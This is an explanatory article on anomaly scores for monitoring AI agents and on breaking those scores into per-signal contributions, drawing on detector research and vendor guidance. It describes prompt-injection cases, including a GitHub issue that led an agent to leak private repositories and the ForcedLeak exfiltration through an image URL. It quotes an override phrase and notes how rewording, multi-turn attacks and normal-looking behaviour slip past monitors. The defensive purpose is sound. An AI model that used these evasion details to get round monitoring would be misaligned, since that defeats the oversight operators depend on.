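# Anomaly scores for AI agents that show which signals raised the alert

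## What is an anomaly score, and what does it mean to break one into parts?

An anomaly score is a number that measures how far an observation departs from ordinary behaviour. Banks compute such scores for card payments, security teams compute them for user accounts and network traffic, and the same technique can be used to monitor AI agents. When the score crosses a set level, the system raises an alert, and somebody has to decide how to respond. The score alone helps little with that decision, because different behaviour can produce the same number. One session may score 3.0 because the agent kept asking for files it had no right to see, and another because the user's job was unusually long. Breaking the score into parts means showing, next to the alert, how much each measured aspect of the behaviour raised or lowered the score.

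### Agents and their records

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions as well as producing text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, users often state the goal in everyday language, and the model reaches the outside world through tools and connecting code, together called scaffolding. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance written by six national cyber agencies, adds memory, outside data sources and planning routines to these components, and notes that some agents start other agents to handle parts of a task.

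A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding software carries out the request. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, gives an example in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. A user asks about the weather in Paris. The model calls a weather tool with the argument "Paris", the tool returns "rainy, 57°F", and the model writes a sentence for the user. If the tool issued refunds or deleted database rows instead, the same steps would change something outside the conversation.

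A trajectory is the ordered sequence of such steps in one task or session. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write it as

T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}

where I is the instruction. At each step t the agent produces a thought rₜ (a passage of planning text), takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ, such as a tool's result.

Monitoring systems vary widely in how much of this they keep. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, which are still in development, the record of an agent's run can include the agent's name and version, an identifier for the conversation, the model, the type of any error, and the number of tokens (word fragments) that went in and came out. The text of the messages, including the arguments and results of tool calls, is optional because it is likely to contain personal data. The six agencies ask for a fuller record that covers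 prompts, tool calls, uses of memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. They concede that the resulting logs are large and repetitive, and that useful information is hard to extract from them. Even a full trajectory can have gaps. *AgentSpy* (2026) presents a system that watches agents from outside their own process, partly because trajectories may omit what an agent's helper scripts do. A monitoring system cannot score behaviour that left no record, so that behaviour will be missing from every breakdown of the score.

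### From behaviour to score to alert

Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025), in *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems*, reduce the definitions of "anomaly" in the literature to two conditions: there is some notion of normality, and the observation departs from it considerably. For an agent, the notion of normality comes from a baseline, a record of ordinary behaviour that the operator compares with new behaviour.

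Their review also sorts anomalies into types that apply easily to agents. A single download a thousand times the usual size is a point anomaly. A payroll export on a Sunday night is a contextual anomaly, because the same export would be routine at the end of the month. Two hundred small file reads that together copy a whole archive are a collective anomaly, even though each read is ordinary. A system that scores one tool call at a time is unlikely to detect the copied archive, so the choice of what to score (a call, a session, or a week of sessions) partly determines what the score can show.

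A detector is a function that takes the measurements of a case and returns a number, its score. *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies* (2021) adds a threshold T, and the detector flags a case, raising an alert, when its score exceeds T. Some detectors instead give anomalies lower scores. The detector in Sipple and Youssef's *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) gives 1 to normal observations and 0 to anomalous ones, so it helps to check the direction before comparing scores.

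An anomaly score is usually not a probability. *Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (2021) makes this point about most detectors and adds that it leaves users unsure where to set the threshold. The paper's own detector, DevNet, compares scores with a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the paper interprets a score above 1.96 as a 5% probability that the case came from the same process as the normal ones. That interpretation seems too strong, because the curve gives, at best, the share of normal cases that score that far from the mean. The probability that a given case is normal also depends on how common anomalies are.

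That quantity is the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly bad, and it matters more than newcomers tend to expect. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are bad, a base rate of 0.1%, and a detector raises an alert on 9 of those 10. Its recall, the share of bad sessions it catches, is 90%. If it also raises an alert on 1% of the ordinary sessions, it produces about 100 false alerts, called false positives. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are on bad sessions, is then 9 in 109, or about 8%. On a test set where half of the 10,000 sessions are bad, the same detector would have a precision of about 99%.

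Research on detectors often uses balanced test sets. TrajBench, which Liu and colleagues use for training and testing, pairs each faulty trajectory with a normal one, 63,484 in all. The balance is convenient for training, but precision measured on such a set would not hold in a real deployment, because ordinary cases make up the overwhelming majority of most real streams, as Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015) assume in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*.

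Research in this area often reports two summary figures, F1 and AUC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. In the example, it drops from 0.94 to 0.15 as bad sessions become rare. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking. AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but a detector with an excellent AUC can still fill a reviewer's queue with false positives when bad cases are rare.

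### The additive form

The simplest score that comes apart cleanly is a weighted sum:

S = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each sᵢ is a signal, one measured aspect of behaviour, and each wᵢ is a weight that sets how much that signal counts. The constant b is the score when every signal is zero. The product wᵢsᵢ is the signal's contribution to the score in this case, and the list of these contributions is the breakdown.

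Suppose an operator scores each session of a customer-service agent on three signals, already scaled so that 0 is the agent's usual level. (Putting different signals on one scale is a separate problem.) The numbers in this example are invented, and the alert threshold is 2.5.

| Part of the score | Signal value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value b | | | +0.5 |
| Refused tool calls | 3.0 | 0.8 | +2.4 |
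| Customer records read | 1.5 | 0.6 | +0.9 |
| Steps that a person approved | 2.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Score S | | | 3.0 |

The session's score crosses the threshold, and anyone can check the sum by hand. The refused tool calls contributed most. Had they stayed at their usual level, the score would have been 0.6 and there would have been no alert. Without the 0.9 from the customer records, the score would have been 2.1, which is also under the threshold. So the largest contribution in a breakdown isn't necessarily the only one that mattered. The approvals also mattered because they lowered the score from 3.8, and a display that listed only the signals that raised the score would have left them out.

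In a plain weighted sum, a signal's contribution does not depend on the values of the other signals. If a designer thinks two signals interact, for instance that refused calls are more worrying when the agent is also reading many records, they can add a term for that pair. The score stays additive as long as the breakdown lists that term on its own line.

Contributions also depend on the baseline from which each signal is measured. If the operator had measured refused calls from zero instead of from the usual number, their contribution would be larger, b would be smaller by the same amount, and S would still be 3.0.

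### A sum, a division and a paragraph

People use the word "explanation" for several things that an operator might see beside an alert. *Exathlon* (2020), a benchmark for anomaly detection on time series, lists logical formulas, decision trees and numerical scores for each feature (an input, such as a signal). Siddiqui and colleagues study another form, a list that ranks features by importance without giving amounts and that the analyst uncovers one feature at a time. The test of a breakdown is how the explanation relates to the score. There are three cases, which people often confuse.

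An anomaly score that is additive by design is the sum of its parts, so the breakdown shows exactly how the score was calculated. But an accurate breakdown doesn't make the score a good one, because the weights may be badly chosen.

An opaque detector, such as a neural network, has no such parts to read off, but an operator can still use post-hoc attribution, which divides the finished score among the inputs. The best-known tools are LIME and SHAP, which builds on a rule from game theory called Shapley values. Both tools alter the inputs and measure how the output changes. Diop (2026), in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, objects that these tools query the detector thousands of times for each case and still only approximate it. Diop instead proposes WAND, a detector for tabular data that uses the same directions in the data to flag a case and to explain it, which shows that a detector can be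 explainable by design without being a weighted sum.

Scores that are not additive can also be broken into parts that add up. Sipple and Youssef, who work with sensor data from building equipment and aircraft engines, require the parts of any attribution to sum to the difference between the anomaly's score and the score of a normal reference case. Their preferred method, integrated gradients, achieves this by tracking how the detector's output changes with each input along a path between the two cases. How the total is split depends on the reference. In their two-dimensional illustration, using one normal reference point attributes an anomaly entirely to one dimension, while using another at the same distance attributes it entirely to the other. They consider both answers valid. An additive score also depends on a reference, its zero point, but the designer can fix that once and publish it.

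A written explanation may have no arithmetic link to the score. A language model acting as judge can read a trajectory, return a score of 8 out of 10 and add a paragraph about refused tool calls. The paragraph may be accurate, and a reviewer may well find it easier to use than a table. But the judge could have returned the same paragraph with a score of 5, so the paragraph alone doesn't show how much the refused calls counted. TrajAD, a language model trained to detect anomalies, generates only a verdict (normal or anomalous) and the number of the first faulty step. An operator can use the step number to roll the agent back to the point just before the fault, but the output doesn't include contributions from each signal that add up to a score.

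### Unusual is not harmful, and a contribution is not a cause

An anomaly score measures how far something departs from the ordinary, and many departures are innocent. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of an employee who copies and prints far more than usual for a good reason. The employee is a statistical outlier, but an analyst still has to find out whether anything is wrong.

It is more troubling when a harmful action gets a low score. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate, because a trusted agent is doing the kind of thing it normally does. A score that compares the agent with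 its own past would have little deviation to measure, and a breakdown would show only a small contribution from each signal.

Studies also differ in what they count as bad. Liu and colleagues include trajectories in which the agent completes the task but takes redundant steps, which wastes computing time but may harm nobody. Recall on such anomalies is weak evidence of recall on theft or sabotage.

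The other confusion is between what raised the score and why the agent acted as it did. The refused tool calls supplied 2.4 of the 3.0 points, but the breakdown doesn't show why the agent made them. It would look the same if an administrator had changed the agent's permissions that morning, if the user had asked for something out of bounds, or if the agent had followed hidden instructions in a web page (an attack called prompt injection).

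Sipple and Youssef make a similar distinction. The algorithm outputs symptoms, and an expert combines them with knowledge of the system to reach a diagnosis. One of their datasets comes from a ventilation unit whose temperature sensor failed intermittently, which showed up in the data as airflow far above its target. A breakdown that attributed most of the score to airflow would describe the score correctly, but a technician who took it for a diagnosis would replace the wrong part. Getting from symptom to cause is probably harder with agents. The six agencies warn that an agent can respond to the same prompt with different actions at different times, and that a chain of decisions across several agents can obscure which component went wrong.

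### Why operators want breakdowns now

AI agents can act on live systems faster than people can check them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which let agents directly edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving every step by hand becomes impossible as chains of actions grow longer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that close oversight is costly and reduces the autonomy for which people deploy agents.

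The remaining option is automated monitoring that sends a small share of cases to people. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines the task as tracking behaviour as it unfolds, flagging anomalies, and then either halting the agent or escalating to a human. It warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. Srikumar and Nguyen write that no mature infrastructure exists yet for doing this at scale. Analysts in ordinary cybersecurity already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false positives, and Srikumar and Nguyen expect agent alerts to be harder to judge. For example, if a bank's reviewer receives an alert about an agent that vets new clients, they have to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill with alerts.

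A breakdown gives that reviewer a place to start looking. Sipple and Youssef hypothesize that this saves human work, but that has not yet been confirmed for agents. A breakdown also doesn't reduce the other burden Srikumar and Nguyen describe, which is recording what agents do. Logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call soon becomes impractical, and the data is often split among several companies that do not share it.

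## Which signals can be read from an AI agent's activity?

An agent's log may hold hundreds of messages and tool calls, and a designer has to choose which signals to compute from it. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents 42 signals, some adapted from systems that screen card payments and logins for fraud. The paper's detector computes all 42 each time an agent proposes an action, and scores the session before the agent acts. Depending on the score, it allows the action, restricts it (for example by asking for confirmation) or blocks it.

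Their signals fall into five groups: the content of the prompt, the history of the session, the tool call the agent proposes, the agent's exposure to untrusted content, and patterns across several turns. A turn is one input and the agent's action in response.

### Prompts, sessions and tool calls

Prompt signals come from the text of the current input, such as its length, suspicious keywords, and phrases meant to override the agent's instructions or obtain extra privileges. A customer message containing "ignore your previous instructions" would trigger several of these signals. They take little computation, but an attacker can evade them by rewording the request or spreading it over several messages. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) reports that attacks spread over a long conversation reached success rates as high as 92% in tests on eight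 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download).

Session signals summarise what has happened so far: retries, repeated requests, refused or failed actions, the variety of tools used, and drift, meaning how far the conversation has moved from where it began. Suppose an agent is refused a payroll file, then tries four other routes to it and is refused each time. One refusal is ordinary, but five in ten turns probably deserve review. The cause may be an attacker, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also lists badly specified instructions and errors that compound over a long workflow as causes of unwanted agent actions.

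Tool signals describe only the action that the agent is currently proposing. Yu and colleagues' system has six. Five record which tool the agent wants to use (fetch a web page, summarise, read a local file, send an email or run a shell command), and the sixth flags a mismatch between the tool and the request. For example, the flag is 1 if the user asked for a summary and the agent proposes to send an email. A reviewer can check the tool's name at a glance, but the mismatch flag is harder to check because somebody has to decide what the request covered.

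### Untrusted content

Agents read text that neither the operator nor the user wrote, such as web pages, incoming emails and the output of other agents. The signals in this family record whether such text is present, whether it contains suspicious patterns, whether the session involves sensitive resources, and whether a risky action follows the outside text. Help Net Security describes a case in which an attacker planted instructions in an issue (a public bug report) on the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent read the issue, followed the instructions and leaked data from private repositories, although nothing in the user's prompt would have looked wrong.

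Exposure by itself is a weak signal, because so many agents have it. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports an assessment of 100 agents on the market, which found that nearly all met the conditions for a single hostile document to take them over. If an agent reads outside documents all day, this signal would appear in almost every session, harmless or not. The order of events is more informative, specifically when an agent takes in outside text and then does something it rarely does. But that order can be hard to see when an attacker plants the text in the agent's long-term memory, since the action may come days later in another session.

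### Patterns across turns

With the fifth family, a detector can pick up collective anomalies, such as a confidential file read followed by an email to an outsider, where either step alone could be part of the agent's job. Yu and colleagues compute

- the number of turns between the first sensitive read and a later send to an outside address
- whether the email recipient or file path is new, compared with a profile of harmless sessions (banks flag a login from a new device in the same way)
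- the share of the last three turns that called a high-risk tool, so that two risky calls in three turns give 0.67
- a running total of the risk of the tools used, its change since the last turn, and whether it has only gone up.

*ForcedLeak*, a vulnerability in Salesforce's business agent platform Agentforce, shows the read-then-send pattern. According to Willison, an attacker could put instructions into a public form that creates sales leads. When an employee later asked the agent about that lead, the instructions made it look up the leads' email addresses and put them in the web address of an image. Displaying the image would then send the addresses out. Because the agent didn't need to call an email tool, a signal that counted only emails as "sends" would have stayed at zero.

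Help Net Security describes another case that would be even harder to catch from the agent's log. A fake software package imitated an email integration and silently copied outgoing messages to an attacker's address. The log would probably have shown a normal message to a normal recipient, since the copying happened inside the tool. The operator would also have needed a record of the network traffic to see the new recipient.

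### How well the signals worked in a test

Yu and colleagues found no public collection of labelled multi-turn attacks, so they generated 12,000 synthetic sessions from templates. The attacks follow four scripts. In the first, the agent reads a sensitive file and emails it to an outsider. In the second, it makes harmless web fetches before the read and the send. In the third, it moves from low-risk to high-risk tools, and in the fourth, it makes several sensitive reads in a row and then one send. The test set contains 1,200 harmless and 1,200 adversarial sessions. The detector scores each session at every turn, which gives about 6,000 scored turns.

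In the paper's notation, the score at turn t is

rₜ = f(g(S₁:ₜ))

where S₁:ₜ is the session up to that turn, g computes the 42 signals, and f turns the signals into a score. For f the team used XGBoost, a widely used method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

The detector reached an AUC of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.76. Its strongest competitor, a classifier that read the text of the last three turns through the small language model Qwen3-4B, reached 0.94 and 0.71. The signal-based detector took 4.6 milliseconds per decision on one processor thread, while the text-based one took 43 on a graphics card. It also stopped 92% of the attack sessions before they did harm, compared with 77% for its competitor. The signal-based detector's recall at single moments was only 0.66, but this matters less because it needs to catch an attack session only once before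 the damage. An attack session also counts as adversarial from its first turn, when the log may contain nothing suspicious.

The false alerts are more worrying. The signal-based detector had a precision of 0.90, compared with 0.99 for the text-based one. For every 100 adversarial moments in the test set, the signal-based detector raised about 7 false alerts and the text-based one fewer than 1. At a realistic base rate, this difference could matter more than the lead in F1. An operator could raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, and the higher AUC gives some reason to hope that the signals would still compare well, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

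They also compared their detector with a classifier that saw only the current turn, which scored an F1 of 0.26. This is weak evidence about real prompts, because the team built the corpus so that single prompts reveal almost nothing, and they acknowledge that this design caused the poor result. Single prompts would reveal more in cruder attacks, which may well be common.

### Which family matters most

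To find out what each family added, the team retrained the detector on one family at a time, and then on all the families except one.

| Family | Signals | F1, this family alone | F1, all the others | Attacks stopped, all the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt content | 11 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 87% |
| Session history | 8 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 86% |
| Proposed tool call | 6 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 95% |
| Untrusted content | 6 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 97% |
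| Patterns across turns | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 76% |

In this experiment, the detector stopped 94% of the attacks and had an F1 of 0.81 when it used all 42 signals. The patterns across turns alone perform almost as well, and dropping them cuts F1 to 0.68. Yu and colleagues conclude that this family of signals matters most. The share of attacks stopped supports this conclusion, but removing the session history lowers F1 slightly more, to 0.65. The tool signals alone are useless as an alarm, presumably because harmless sessions also read files and send emails.

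Small differences in the table are not very reliable. The full detector's F1 is 0.76 in the paper's main results but 0.81 in this experiment, and Yu and colleagues do not explain why. The gap is as large as the detector's lead over the text-based classifier.

A deeper problem is that the signals resemble the simulated attacks. Three of the four attack scripts consist of sensitive reads followed by an outside send, and one signal measures the distance between those two events. Another signal checks whether risk has only gone up, and the remaining script is a steady climb in risk. The experiment therefore shows that the signals detect patterns their designers had in mind. It remains unclear whether they would detect attacks nobody anticipated, and the team acknowledges that simulated data can't reflect the variety of real attacks.

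The detector's score also isn't additive. An operator can read every input, since "new recipient: yes" needs no interpretation, but can't tell from the score how much each signal contributed. Each of the 180 trees can check up to four different signals in a row, for example whether the recipient is new and, if so, whether there was a recent sensitive read and more than one refusal. The tree's output depends on the combination, and there is no natural way to divide it among the signals. To get a breakdown from this detector, an operator would have to use post-hoc attribution or replace XGBoost with a simpler formula.

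### Normal for whom?

Whether an agent's activity looks unusual depends on whose past behaviour is used as the baseline. For example, a recipient counts as first-seen if it is missing from the baseline record, and 400 database reads is a lot if the usual number is 10.

In the conference talk *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described a monitoring system that Salesforce runs on its customers' agents. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a set of notes that draws on the talk, explains that the system keeps separate baselines for the user, the agent and the customer organisation. For example, a personnel manager might ask an agent that normally answers questions about holidays to pull 400 salary records. If the manager makes similar requests every quarter, this one is normal against the user's baseline, but it deviates sharply from the agent's because the agent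 has never done this before. The organisation's baseline shows whether any other agent in the company behaves this way.

The signals describe how an agent accesses data. Some measure depth, such as how often a session queries the database and whether it accesses fields that agents rarely read. Others measure breadth, such as the number of different tables and records it accesses. The system measures how far each signal is from its rolling average, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the values usually vary).

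According to Rittinghouse and Huang, the system reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without anyone reading what customers typed. This is good evidence that a large operator can monitor agents without prompt signals, which matters where privacy rules block access to the text. The alert count is weaker evidence that the monitoring works, because an operator can get any number of alerts by moving the threshold, and the count doesn't show how many bad sessions stayed below it.

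Deviations from the user, agent and organisation baselines often occur together. A company's first annual audit, for example, could push all three outside their normal ranges on the same afternoon. A breakdown of the anomaly score would then make this one cause look like three separate reasons for concern. The notes also include the claim that a session which departs from all three baselines at once is nearly impossible by chance, but that would be right only if the three varied independently.

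Vendors' own tools tend to keep a baseline for each agent. Boomi's *Detecting anomalies*, a manual page for a commercial monitoring product, describes a simple method. The product computes each metric's average and standard deviation over 30 days and flags any hour in which the metric is too far from its average. The alert shows the value beside its normal range, which helps a reviewer. But the six metrics are the number of times the agent ran, three measures of time, and the amounts of text in and out. None of them would show that an agent had contacted a new recipient or read sensitive data. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, advises against relying on performance metrics alone. It adds behavioural metrics, such as how often the agent picks each tool and how often it hands a case to a human.

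Baselines for sequences of actions need more care because the order of actions can vary between normal sessions. *TraceAegis* (2025) gives the example of a medical agent guiding a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, which can acceptably consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. A detector that expected one fixed order would wrongly flag sessions that used the other. *TraceAegis* instead looks for shorter runs of tool calls that stay stable from session to session.

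### New agents, brief agents and borrowed identities

A new agent has no past activity to use as a baseline. AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before relying on one. The notes on Salesforce's system mention about 14 days, though according to them no published study has established the right length. Boomi's product evaluates new agents on whatever data it has. It also treats each version of an agent separately, so an update appears to restart the record. This is sensible because a new version may behave differently, but an agent with weekly updates would never build up a full month of data.

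AWS notes that a baseline frozen on the day of deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends rolling windows, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or longer for stable ones. With a rolling window, however, slow changes become part of what is normal. An agent that reads slightly more customer records each week might never differ much from its recent behavior. Comparing it with an older, fixed baseline as well would reveal the drift.

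Some agents run too briefly to have a baseline of their own. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, a software company's security chief describes AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic without being able to tell which agent produced it. If the operator records which program started each agent, the best available comparison is probably with other agents that the same program started for the same kind of job.

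An agent acting for someone else may have a good reason to use that person's permissions to enter a system the person never opens, so access that is unusual for the person isn't necessarily suspicious. The habits that make people predictable don't help much either. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an executive at the security vendor Exabeam points out that activity at 3 am is suspicious for an employee but ordinary for an agent, and that an agent may contact dozens of services within seconds. If the person and the agent use the same account, their histories mix and the baseline fits neither. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* mentions a survey in which 68% of organisations could not accurately tell agent activity from human activity.

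These difficulties appear in a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, published by the company Abnormal AI in November 2026. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46% said they could not establish safe baselines for agents, while IT Brew gives 43.6% for what appears to be the same finding. Help Net Security reports that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at establishing baselines. About half keep baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins.

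Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring and had extended its product to agents only six weeks earlier, according to *Abnormal AI Expands Detection to AI Agents and Cloud* (Blake, 2026). It gains if companies believe they have a problem with baselines. The answers are also self-assessments, and they are not entirely consistent. About 72% of respondents said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people. Perhaps they were thinking of service accounts, which may run the same backup every night. The survey still supports the modest claim that many large organisations have no agent baseline they trust.

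Just over half of the respondents said that their organisations typically needed at least four hours after detecting an anomaly to finish investigating and fixing it. That figure covers all behavioural anomalies, so the time for agents alone could be longer or shorter.

### What makes a signal useful in a breakdown

A signal can improve a detector but be of little help to the person reading the alert, who needs signals they can check against the log. A reviewer can easily check "First email to this address" by finding the message in the log and searching for earlier ones. No line in the log corresponds to "Drift: 0.7", so the reviewer would have to reread the conversation and form their own opinion, which is the work the breakdown was supposed to save.

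Checking also requires a record that someone can follow. ITPro reports that in a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs, part of another security vendor, only 12.5% said they could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome. More than six in ten expected to need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what an agent had done the day before. At those organisations, a reviewer would have to trust the number without checking it, even if the signal was well chosen.

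A good signal also measures one thing. According to the notes on Salesforce's system, its designers tried scoring the complexity of database queries and found it misleading. Agents write their own queries, so a query's complexity mostly reflects the agent's design and reveals little about what the user intended. A high contribution from such a signal would leave the reviewer unsure whom to investigate. Yu and colleagues' running total of tool risk has a milder form of this problem, since either one dangerous call or many slightly risky ones can raise it. Listing the calls in the total would fix this.

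The reverse problem occurs when one event raises several signals. If an agent reads two confidential files and emails them to a stranger, it can trigger four signals: the read-then-send distance, the burst of risky calls, the running total and the new-recipient flag. A reviewer may then count the four lines in the breakdown as four pieces of evidence. A designer can merge the overlapping signals, or group them under one heading to show that they describe the same few minutes of activity.

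## How are unlike signals put on one scale and added?

An agent's signals come in different units. The number of records read may run into the thousands, while a flag for a new email recipient is either 0 or 1. If a designer added the raw values, the record count would dominate the total, so each signal must first be converted to a common scale. Most designers choose among three: distance from the usual value, rarity among ordinary sessions, and the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the signal appears in bad and in ordinary sessions. The choice determines what each line of the breakdown means and whether it makes sense to add the lines.

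### Distance from the usual value

A few extreme sessions in the baseline can distort the averages and standard deviations that Boomi's product and Salesforce's system rely on. Suppose an agent read 8, 9, 10, 12 and 100 records in its last five sessions and now reads 30. The average is 27.8 and the standard deviation is about 36, so 30 looks normal.

The robust z-score uses medians instead:

z = (x − median) / MAD

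The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the values' distances from their median. In the example, the median is 10, the distances are 2, 1, 0, 2 and 90, and the MAD is 2. The new session scores (30 − 10) / 2 = 10, which is unusually high. Some software multiplies the MAD by about 1.48 so that the score matches an ordinary z-score on bell-shaped data. The new session would then score 6.7, so the two versions need different thresholds.

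Diop explains that a single extreme value can ruin the average and the standard deviation, whereas the median and the MAD stay reliable until about half the data is bad. But on clean, bell-shaped data, the MAD needs nearly three times as many observations as the standard deviation to be equally precise.

SecureAuth's *Anomalies*, a manual page for a product that monitors AI agents and their users, shows the scale in use. The product compares each hour's tool-call count with counts for the same hour of the day over the past 60 days. It flags a user at 3.5 robust deviations and an agent at 5, provided there were at least 30 calls. Severity rises to medium at 8, high at 20 and critical at 40. On a bell curve, a value 40 MADs from the median would almost never occur, so these bands only make sense if ordinary activity has long tails.

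Long tails make robust z-scores hard to add. A score of 8 may occur every week on a signal with long tails and once in a decade on a signal without them, but it adds 8 to the sum in both cases. SecureAuth avoids this problem by raising a separate anomaly for each detector.

The MAD also fails on some common patterns. If an agent reads about 10 records on half its days and about 500 on the others, the gap between the two groups inflates the MAD, so hardly any value looks unusual. Diop adds a second measure for such data, based on the gaps between neighbouring values. A MAD of zero is probably a more common problem with agents. Most sessions contain no refused calls, so the median and the MAD are both zero, and the formula divides by zero. One way to avoid this is to use a fixed limit instead of a baseline, as SecureAuth does when it flags 10 or more calls blocked by its policies in an hour.

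### Rarity

A rarity score is the negative logarithm of a tail probability:

r = −log₁₀ P(X ≥ x)

The tail probability, P(X ≥ x), is the share of ordinary sessions in which the signal is at least as high as the value observed. A value scores 1 if 1 in 10 ordinary sessions reach it, 2 if 1 in 100 do, and so on. For a yes/no flag, the tail probability is the share of ordinary sessions that have the flag.

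A score on this scale means the same thing for every signal, whatever the signal's units and however long its tails. Because the scores are logarithms, adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If 1 in 100 sessions have a very high number of tool calls, 1 in 10 have a sensitive read, and the two are independent, then 1 in 1,000 have both, and the scores of 2 and 1 add up to 3.

The number of sessions in the baseline limits how high a signal can score. A baseline of 10,000 sessions contains no evidence about events rarer than 1 in 10,000, so a signal can hardly score above 4. A session that reads twice as many records as any before it therefore gets the same score as one that reads a thousand times as many.

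Three well-known anomaly detectors compute their scores as sums of this kind. All three were designed for general tables of data, not for AI agents.

The simplest is HBOS, which Goldstein and Dengel (2012), in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)*, built for speed on large datasets. It draws a histogram for each signal and scales it so that the tallest bar has height 1. The score of a case is

HBOS = Σ log(1/hᵢ)

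where hᵢ is the height of the bar into which the case falls on signal i. Suppose an agent uses its search tool for 60% of its calls and its email tool for 0.6%. The bars have heights 1 and 0.01, so in base-10 logs a search contributes 0 and an email contributes 2. Because HBOS uses the height of the bar rather than the tail, it can also detect a value that is rare without being extreme, such as 200 records from the agent that normally reads either 10 or 500. An empty bar would give an infinite contribution, so an operator who scores new sessions against an old histogram has to set a minimum height.

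*ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses tail probabilities directly. For each signal, it computes the share of cases at or below the observed value (the left tail) and the share at or above it (the right tail). It then sums the negative logs of these shares across signals in three ways: with only left tails, with only right tails, and with the longer tail of each signal's distribution. The final score is the largest of the three sums.

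An ECOD score breaks down into the terms of the largest sum. For a cell sample from a breast cancer dataset, Li and colleagues plot the contributions of nine features against a reference line at the 99th percentile. Three features reach the line, including uniformity of cell size. They also suggest a fixed line at −ln(0.01) = 4.61, which is 2 in base-10 logs.

When the score is the largest of three sums, the line for refused calls may measure how unusually high the count was in one alert and how unusually low it was in the next. For agents, a designer usually knows which direction is worrying and can choose that direction in advance, as SecureAuth does by ignoring every dip below the baseline.

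LODA, which Pevný (2016) presents in *Loda*, is additive in a looser sense. It mixes a few signals at random into a single number, makes a histogram of that number, and repeats this many times. The score is the average of the negative logs:

LODA = −(1/k) Σ log pᵢ

where k is the number of mixtures and pᵢ is the estimated density of the case on mixture i. The terms add up exactly, but each belongs to a mixture such as "0.8 × refusals − 1.3 × records read", which a reviewer can't check against the log. To find out how much refusals mattered, LODA compares the terms from mixtures that include refusals with the terms from those that don't. The result is a useful ranking of signals, but it isn't a list of contributions that sum to the score.

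The mixtures can expose some unusual combinations of signals, whereas HBOS and ECOD score each signal separately. *Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)* (2025) names this as the main limitation of HBOS. If payroll exports are common and so is work on Sunday nights, neither detector would score a payroll export on a Sunday night as unusual unless the designer had added a term for that pair.

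### Weight of evidence

Rarity scores take no account of what bad sessions look like. The likelihood ratio does, and its logarithm is known as the weight of evidence:

W = log₁₀ [P(signal | bad) / P(signal | ordinary)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(signal | bad) is the share of bad sessions in which the signal appears. Alan Turing used the measure in 1941 to help break German naval codes, and the statistician I. J. Good, who gives its history in *Weight of Evidence*, worked with him. Its appeal is a simple rule that follows from Bayes' theorem:

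final log-odds = initial log-odds + weight of evidence

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The base rate sets the initial odds, and each signal then raises or lowers them. In logarithms, this is the additive form again, with the initial log-odds as the starting value b and a weight of 1 on every line. The total is also a log-odds, so it can be converted into a probability, unlike a sum of z-scores or a sum of rarities.

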